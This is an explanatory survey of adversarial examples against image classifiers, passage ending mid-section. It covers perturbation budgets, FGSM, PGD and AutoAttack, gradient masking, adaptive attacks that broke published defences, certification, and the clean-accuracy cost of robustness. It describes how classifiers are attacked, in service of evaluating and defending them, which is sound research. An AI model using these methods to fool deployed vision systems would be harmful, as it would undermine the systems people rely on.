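# Defending image classifiers against adversarial examples by changing their weights: methods, measurement and the cost in clean accuracy

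## Small perturbations and the weights that respond to them

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on labelled pictures. In 2013 researchers reported that they could make such a network return a wrong label by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Some defences clean the picture before the network receives it, and some try to detect the tampering. Others change the network's weights so that a small change in the picture has less effect on the result. Networks with weights changed this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and it is still unclear how much of that loss is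 avoidable.

Robustness to small, bounded changes is a narrow problem and easy to state. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day".

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The stored values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so they lie between 0 and 1.

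A convolutional network turns that list into a label in stages called layers. The main part of a convolutional layer is the filter, a small block of weights. The computer places the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight over it, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum into a new grid. It then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right gives a large sum wherever a bright area has a dark one to its right. AlexNet, a network from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights, and moves four pixels at a time. The second layer applies its own filters to the 96 grids that result.

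The network also applies operations that have no weights between the weighted sums. A rectifier replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear operation like this, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grids. The network usually ends with one or more fully connected layers, where every output has its own weight for every input. The last of these produces one score per class, called a logit. AlexNet's last layer turns 4,096 numbers into 1,000 logits. The class with the highest logit is the label.

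The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 7.1 for "cat", 5.9 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 1.2. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive, so an attacker has to push the margin below zero.

Training starts from random weights. For each batch of pictures, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability, and the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Attackers use the same calculation, but they hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change with each pixel.

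Most of the evidence on defences comes from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. The third dataset is ImageNet, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that grew up around it. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than 1.2 million training images. The labels of its official test set are not public, so researchers normally measure accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

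### What the attacker may change

Any classifier will change its answer if the attacker may swap the cat for a dog, so the definition of an adversarial example needs a limit. Write x for the original picture and δ for the list of changes, the perturbation. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ that gets a wrong label although the size of δ is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. Two measures dominate:

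- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary length of δ as a vector. The attacker can spread this budget over the whole picture or spend it on a few pixels.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models under the usual perturbation budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ for both CIFAR datasets, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. For changes spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 budget is tighter than the ℓ∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 values in the image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, while a length of 0.5 allows a change of only slightly more than 2/255 per value.

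Rando and colleagues explain that researchers adopted limits on these norms as a proxy for visual similarity, and that resisting perturbations within those limits is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Neither norm measures what people notice. For example, a small rotation of the picture can be a huge change in either norm. The proxy is useful because it makes defences comparable.

The definition also covers what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, and says the main reason for assuming this is to test against the worst case. NIST considers a black-box attacker, who can at most submit pictures and read the answers, the more practical threat. But keeping the system secret is weak protection, as the first experiments suggested.

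The term "adversarial examples" first appears in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation, measured in ℓ2 norm, that would produce it while keeping all pixel values valid. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish from the original by eye. AlexNet classified all the perturbed pictures in one set as "ostrich".

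Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, perturbations with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but half were still labelled correctly. The perturbations also worked across networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on separate halves of MNIST and enlarged the perturbations made for one of them to a size of 0.1. The other network then mislabelled 43% of the pictures, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

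### Why tiny changes add up

The gap between noise and a chosen perturbation is easiest to understand in a classifier with no hidden layers. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A perturbation changes the margin s by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker reduces the margin most by lowering every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raising every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each term then equals −ε|wᵢ|, so the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) write this as εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.

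A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 pixel values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one pixel value can lower the margin by only 0.0003, but changing all of them against the weights lowers it by 0.96. If the changes have random signs instead, most of the terms cancel and the margin typically moves by 0.017, which is √3,072, or about 55, times less. That noise is far too small to change the label of a picture with a margin of 0.5, but an attacker can change the label with an ε of only 0.5/30.72, just over 4/255.

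In the ℓ2 norm, the best perturbation is proportional to w, and it lowers the margin by ε times the length of w, which is 0.55 here. A budget of 0.5 therefore lowers the margin by 0.28, and the same picture is safe. The same classifier can thus be robust on a picture at one of the budgets "0.5" and "8/255" but not at the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the linear attack on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. This budget is large, but people can still read the digits because the images are nearly pure black and white.

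The size of the perturbation needed to flip a label depends on the margin divided by the size of the weights, so having many pixels does not by itself make a picture vulnerable. For example, a classifier could tell light pictures, with all values at 0.75, from dark ones at 0.25, using equal weights and a threshold halfway between. Adding pixels increases the attacker's effect and the margin in the same proportion, so the label flips at ε = 0.25 whether the picture has ten pixels or ten million. Halving all the weights and the constant b also halves both the attacker's effect and the margin, so a useful defence has to change the pattern of the weights.

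In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasing weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. The average distortion an attacker needed rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, while the error on unperturbed test images rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. These classifiers are weak, but the same trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy recurs with much better networks.

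### From one layer to many

Over a short enough distance, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attacked deep networks by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient, a single step that takes little compute. On one MNIST network, this produced an error rate of 89.4% at the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. They argued that such networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, being built from nearly linear parts that make training easy.

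The strict version of that claim is wrong. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within separate regions of its input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary images and their adversarial counterparts lay in different regions. The path towards the adversarial image crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for random convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. With high probability, one step is enough, and for typical images its ℓ2 norm is on the order of the image's ℓ2 norm divided by √d, where d is the number of input values.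 For 3,072 input values, that would be about 2% of the image's norm, times a constant that the proof does not specify. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth substitute for ReLU.

Their argument only requires the gradient to stay roughly the same along the way, so it may well be compatible with the many boundaries measured in 2019. It also concerns untrained networks, and if networks with random weights already have the problem, bad training data or overfitting cannot be the whole explanation.

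In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input (for a plain matrix of weights, this is the spectral norm). The bounds ran from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. They noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, though large bounds do not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training but reported no trial of the idea. *Parseval Networks* (2017) turned it into a working method that keeps the stretch of every hidden layer small, for example at 1.

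### Adversarial training, and defences that act on the weights

The defence that became the standard took a different route. In adversarial training, the training program attacks the current network at every step, finds perturbed pictures within the budget that raise the loss, and updates the weights on those pictures with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum,

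min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for all the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on attacked MNIST pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison stands at 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, and at 93.6% on unperturbed pictures, where the best ordinary model gets 99.5%. Any other defence has to be judged against figures like these, and many of the methods that act on weights are add-ons to adversarial training, not rivals to it.

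Adversarial training changes the weights indirectly, through the training images, and allows any weights that fit them. A parameter-level defence acts on the weights directly. It may limit the norm of each layer, or build the layer so that it cannot amplify a change in its input, whatever values its weights take. It may smooth a filter or fix it in advance, or remove some weights and store the rest at lower precision. Some methods perturb the weights during training, or average them over many training steps, to find a solution that depends less on their exact values. Others edit the network after training.

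Input cleaning leaves the weights unchanged and adds a program that alters the picture before classification. A detector also leaves the classifier unchanged, but flags suspicious pictures. Both add a component that a white-box attacker must take into account. Changing the weights, by contrast, usually leaves a single network that maps pixels to logits. The attacker can follow its gradient as before, though some changes make that gradient less useful without removing the adversarial examples. All of these defenses assume that the attacker controls only the picture. Limiting how strongly a network responds to its input does not address attacks that overwrite the weights stored in memory.

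## How robustness and its cost in clean accuracy are measured

Researchers who propose a defence usually report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that stays correct whatever an attacker does within the budget. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy = (number of images i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / N,

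where f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. The attacker may also leave the picture alone (δ = 0), so an image that the network gets wrong anyway counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy.

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the test set. Robust accuracy cannot be computed exactly from its formula for any network of useful size, because the formula covers every perturbation δ within the budget. Even if colours can only move in whole steps of 1/255, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and the number of possible perturbations then has 3,780 digits. Better algorithms do not remove this difficulty in general, because the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2020).

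Researchers estimate a network's true robust accuracy by finding upper and lower bounds. An attack that succeeds on an image shows that the network is not robust there, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. The robust accuracy that papers report is nearly always accuracy under a named attack, which is an upper bound on the true value. To get a lower bound, researchers must prove, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

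### Attacks with one step and with many

The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues goes by the name fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. With ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, it sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

which is the best possible attack if the loss rises in a straight line across the whole budget. In a deep network the slope changes on the way, and a full-sized step can jump over a nearby adversarial example or land where the loss is lower than at the start.

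Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The program starts at a random point within the budget and moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit and keeps all values between 0 and 1. It repeats the step and the clipping tens or hundreds of times. For example, a budget of 8/255 allows a pixel value of 0.400 to vary between 0.369 and 0.431. From a random start at 0.420, two upward steps of 2/255 lead to 0.428 and then 0.436, and clipping brings the last value back to 0.431. In the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign, scaled to length α, and clipping shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

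The extra steps make a large difference. Adversarial training with FGSM takes little compute, but it can produce networks that withstand only FGSM. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a case in WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of filters. After FGSM training at 8/255, it labelled 84.89% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% under a stronger set of attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) attributes this kind of collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that the network learns instead of real robustness.

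### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, and whoever tests a defence with badly chosen ones will flatter it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame two of its parts in particular: the fixed step size and the usual loss. That loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient is

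∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ (summed over the wrong classes i),

where z stands for the logits and p for the probabilities. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and all the other pᵢ are close to zero, and the gradient is too.

When there is only one other class, a logit margin of 1.2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.77, which leaves plenty of gradient for PGD to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the predicted labels nor which inputs are adversarial examples. But the margin becomes 120 and the other class's probability falls below 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. PGD on the cross-entropy loss, even with an improved step size, reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced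 it to about 40%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune anything. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first steps have size 2ε. At fixed checkpoints the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and goes back to the best point so far.
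- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a ratio of logit differences. In its simplest form the loss is minus the margin, divided by the difference between the highest and the third-highest logit. With logits of 7.1, 5.9 and 3.1 that gives −1.2/4.0 = −0.3, and multiplying the logits by 100 still gives −0.3. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one wrong class at a time, for nine classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine wrong classes, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
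- Square Attack needs no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and gives up after 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that have no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack combines different attacks because each can fail badly on its own. On one CIFAR-10 network with 93.52% clean accuracy, robust accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and 0% under APGD-DLR.

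A PGD score overstates robustness, and without an AutoAttack score it is hard to guess by how much. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained with an improved one-step method kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Certificates and distances

A certificate is a proof that one particular image keeps its label under every perturbation within the budget, usually by way of a bound on how far the network can amplify a change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that also have such a proof. So

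certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack nearly agree. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its developers had verified 93.32% of the test images and AutoAttack left 93.96% correct, so the true robust accuracy lies within an interval of 0.64 points. Such a narrow interval is unusual. Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often fall far short of a network's real robustness, especially if its training did not prepare it for certification. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the proof is loose. However, no later attack can overturn a correct certificate, whereas any accuracy measured under attack may drop under a stronger one.

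Both measures test every image at one budget. A minimum-distance attack instead looks for the nearest adversarial example to each image. The best-known family, by Carlini and Wagner, maximises L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖ and searches for the λ that gives the smallest successful change. The resulting distances give the robust accuracy at any ε, which is the share of images that are correctly labelled and have a distance greater than ε. Papers sometimes report only the average distance, which can be the same for networks with very different robust accuracy. If half of one network's images have a distance of 0.1 and half 1.9, the average is 1.0, the same as for a network where every distance is 1.0. At a budget of 0.5, the first network scores 50% and the second 100%. The measured distances are also upper bounds, since an attack may miss the nearest example.

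The CLEVER score, which a team at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presented in 2018, estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example without running an attack. The method samples random points around the picture, computes how steeply the margin changes at each, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. The score is the margin divided by that slope, so a margin of 1.2 and a steepest slope of 4 per unit of ℓ2 distance give a score of 0.3. A guaranteed maximum slope would make the score a certificate, but the slope is estimated from samples, so the score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the distance. Anything that reduces the gradient at the sampled points also raises the score, even if the network is no more robust.

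### Gradient masking

The model with the oversized logits is an example of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Defences that change the network itself are prone to gradient masking, which is hard to distinguish from real robustness. A network that really responds less to its input has small gradients, but a network with masked gradients may also have small gradients at the points the attack visits, and a failed PGD run looks the same in both cases.

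Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sort the causes into gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that are random, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep calculations. In modified networks the usual culprits are these:

- Saturated activations. Some networks pass their sums through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 at zero but only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20. If a defence pushes the sums towards the extremes, the slopes all but disappear, and the gradient is a product of such slopes over many layers.
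- Discrete steps. A rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Storing the weights at low precision does not have this effect, because the logits still vary smoothly with the picture. Rounding the numbers that pass between layers does.
- Random weights. If the network draws fresh noise for every picture, a gradient from one draw partly follows the noise, and the next draw undoes some of the attacker's progress.

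Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an evaluation has run into masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack without any budget still fails on some images. With no limit on the changes, accuracy should fall to zero.
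- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not give the attacker more successes.

Other researchers began using the list as a test for defences, although Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing the test does not rule out gradient obfuscation in networks with injected noise.

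RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues started, is stricter and admits only networks that have non-zero gradients in general, give the same output every time, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules keep its scores comparable, but they exclude defences that round activations or draw random weights at test time. The scores for those defences therefore come from attacks their own developers chose.

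### Adaptive attacks

Masked gradients can make a defence look more robust than it is, so evaluators need to attack it with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues did this for nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, withstood the attacks.

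One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of the numbers inside the network to zero each time it runs. Its developers had attacked it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the logits but a smooth ramp in its place to compute the gradient. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy at this budget was 80%, and the attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because training had used a weak attack and the network had learned to withstand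 only that.

By 2020 nearly every defence paper included an adaptive attack of some kind. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences, using only known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that had broken a different defence. In one case the network passed its logits through log(exp(y)), which leaves them mathematically unchanged but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

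The case closest to weight-level defences is k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest numbers in each layer's output and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture change which numbers are kept, so the logits jump. The designers intended this to make the gradient less useful to an attacker. They claimed that the defence, combined with adversarial training, had 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture to smooth out the jumps. Following this averaged gradient for 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

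AutoAttack alone would also have overestimated robustness, though by less than the designers' tests. On a k-winners-take-all model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues got it down to 7.40% just by repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts. Square Attack, which is black-box, had beaten all the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, a sign that 18.50% was still too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning if that difference exceeds 0.2 points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test.

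More recent work mostly extends these checks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes screening every network for masked gradients first, then attacking it under several norms and reporting the worst result. It also cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings, so adversarially trained networks need screening too. In Talluri's own experiments, the worst case over several norms was 23.5 points below the average. That figure comes from one author testing a new tool, but it is consistent with the fact that robust models are usually trained against a single norm.

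The choice of attack matters at least as much outside the usual norms. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that can change a few pixels by any amount. When up to 20 pixels could be changed, one CIFAR-10 network trained against such attacks scored 75.4% under one attack and 34.8% under another.

### Comparing budgets

Papers on layers that cannot amplify a perturbation usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Papers on adversarial training usually report accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The ℓ∞ limit allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 (√3,072 × 8/255), about 12 times the certified radius, even though 8/255 is the smaller number. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.141 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.65 of a colour step, less than the smallest change an ordinary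 image file can record. If it is concentrated on one value, it changes that value by 36 steps, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8.

Neither budget contains the other, and certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy while accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound. A network with 70% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 could therefore be more or less robust than one with 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget allows also grows with image size. On ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels, even the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

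CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so a network that always answers "cat" gets 10% clean accuracy, and also 10% robust and certified accuracy at any budget. A constant answer scores 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A certified accuracy of 15% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a weak result, even at a large radius. A network that does use the image can fall below 10% under attack, because the attacker can turn every right answer into a wrong one.

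### The cost in clean accuracy

How much clean accuracy a robust model has lost depends on what an ordinary network would have scored, so a reported clean accuracy of 84% is not enough to measure the loss. Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, makes the comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The clean-accuracy gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinary reference model, so a negative gap is a loss.

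Bunzel compares the robust models with several references. Some come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results: the best ordinary model on the dataset, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best up to the year the robust model came out. Another is an ordinary network of the same architecture. The table gives the robust models' mean accuracies in per cent and the mean gaps in percentage points.

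| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
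| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Robust models have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models under every reference, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which reference is used. On ImageNet, the gap nearly halves when the reference is the median ordinary model instead of the best one. The best ordinary model, CoCa, reached 91.0% after pretraining on billions of other images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. Much of the 17.88-point gap to the best model must therefore come from data and scale, and very little of it reflects robustness. Comparing models from the same year changes almost nothing, because the best ordinary models appeared early and kept the record.

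The comparison with the same architecture is the most useful of these, but for 94 models Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary network with exactly that architecture. The reference for these models is a proxy, a related network with a known score. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a frequent choice in robustness research, is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The leading robust model under the ℓ2 budget beats that score by 0.17 points. Making this model robust may still have lowered its clean accuracy, since an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably score higher than the proxy.

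On CIFAR-100 the proxies seem to err in the other direction. Bunzel puts the leading model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy score of 95.34%, which is the proxy's score on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. So the mean gap of 17.47 points is probably too large, and the 13.96 points from exact matches is a better guide, though it comes from only ten models.

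Other choices make the loss in clean accuracy look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were trained on extra data, which raises their clean accuracy, while many of the matched ordinary networks had only the standard training set. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from an older training recipe, although a better one exists. A loss of 7 or 8 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is therefore a reasonable estimate for the average published model, though the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The estimate also averages over seven years of work. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget was 86.99% for those from 2019 and 91.42% for those from 2024, and on ImageNet it rose from 62.56% to 77.35%.

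The current leaders do better than these averages. According to Bunzel, MeanSparse models lead all four RobustBench rankings. MeanSparse edits an adversarially trained network after training. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the leader has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 92.23% and 66.58% for the leader in early 2021. The current leaders' figures are 95.51% and 87.28% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget, 75.13% and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and 78.80% and 62.12% on ImageNet. The ImageNet leader's clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model but only 3.8 points below the median. No model on RobustBench is newer than 2024, so better unranked models may exist.

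For a defence that changes the weights, the most informative comparison is simpler than any of these. The same network is trained on the same data for the same time, with and without the defence, and both versions are tested against the same attacks. The difference in clean accuracy is then due to the defence, at least for that network and budget.

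## How layer norms bound the effect of a perturbation

The bound on amplification that a certificate needs can be computed from the weights alone. The usual method finds the largest factor by which each layer can amplify a change in its input, then multiplies these factors together. The product is always a valid bound, but for ordinary networks it is often far too high to be useful.

### Singular values and the spectral norm

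A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds some constants. The constants are the same for every input, so changing the input by δ always changes the output by Wδ. The length of Wδ depends on the direction of δ as well as its length. For example, the matrix W₁ = diag(3, 0.5) triples the first of two numbers and halves the second. The perturbations of length 1 form a circle, which W₁ turns into an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 0.5, the singular values of W₁.

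Larger matrices do the same in more dimensions: they turn a ball into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm,

‖W‖₂ = max over δ ≠ 0 of ‖Wδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

A perturbation of length 1 that changes both numbers equally grows to length 2.15 under W₁, but an attacker can get length 3 by changing only the first number.

The spectral norm limits how much a layer can amplify a perturbation measured in ℓ2. For ℓ∞, the corresponding quantity is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix. If the matrix has only one row, this sum is ‖w‖₁, which limits how far an attacker can move a linear classifier's output. Most work on layer norms uses ℓ2, and so do the calculations below.

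### From one layer to the whole network

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea of a largest stretch to functions that are not linear. For a function f, it is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

For a linear layer, L is the spectral norm. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives ¼ for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU.

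Suppose a layer g follows a layer h. The first layer stretches a change by at most L(h), and the second stretches the result by at most L(g), so

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ L(g) ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L(g) L(h) ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this step for K linear layers with ReLUs between them gives the product bound,

L(f) ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ × … × ‖W₂‖₂ × ‖W₁‖₂.

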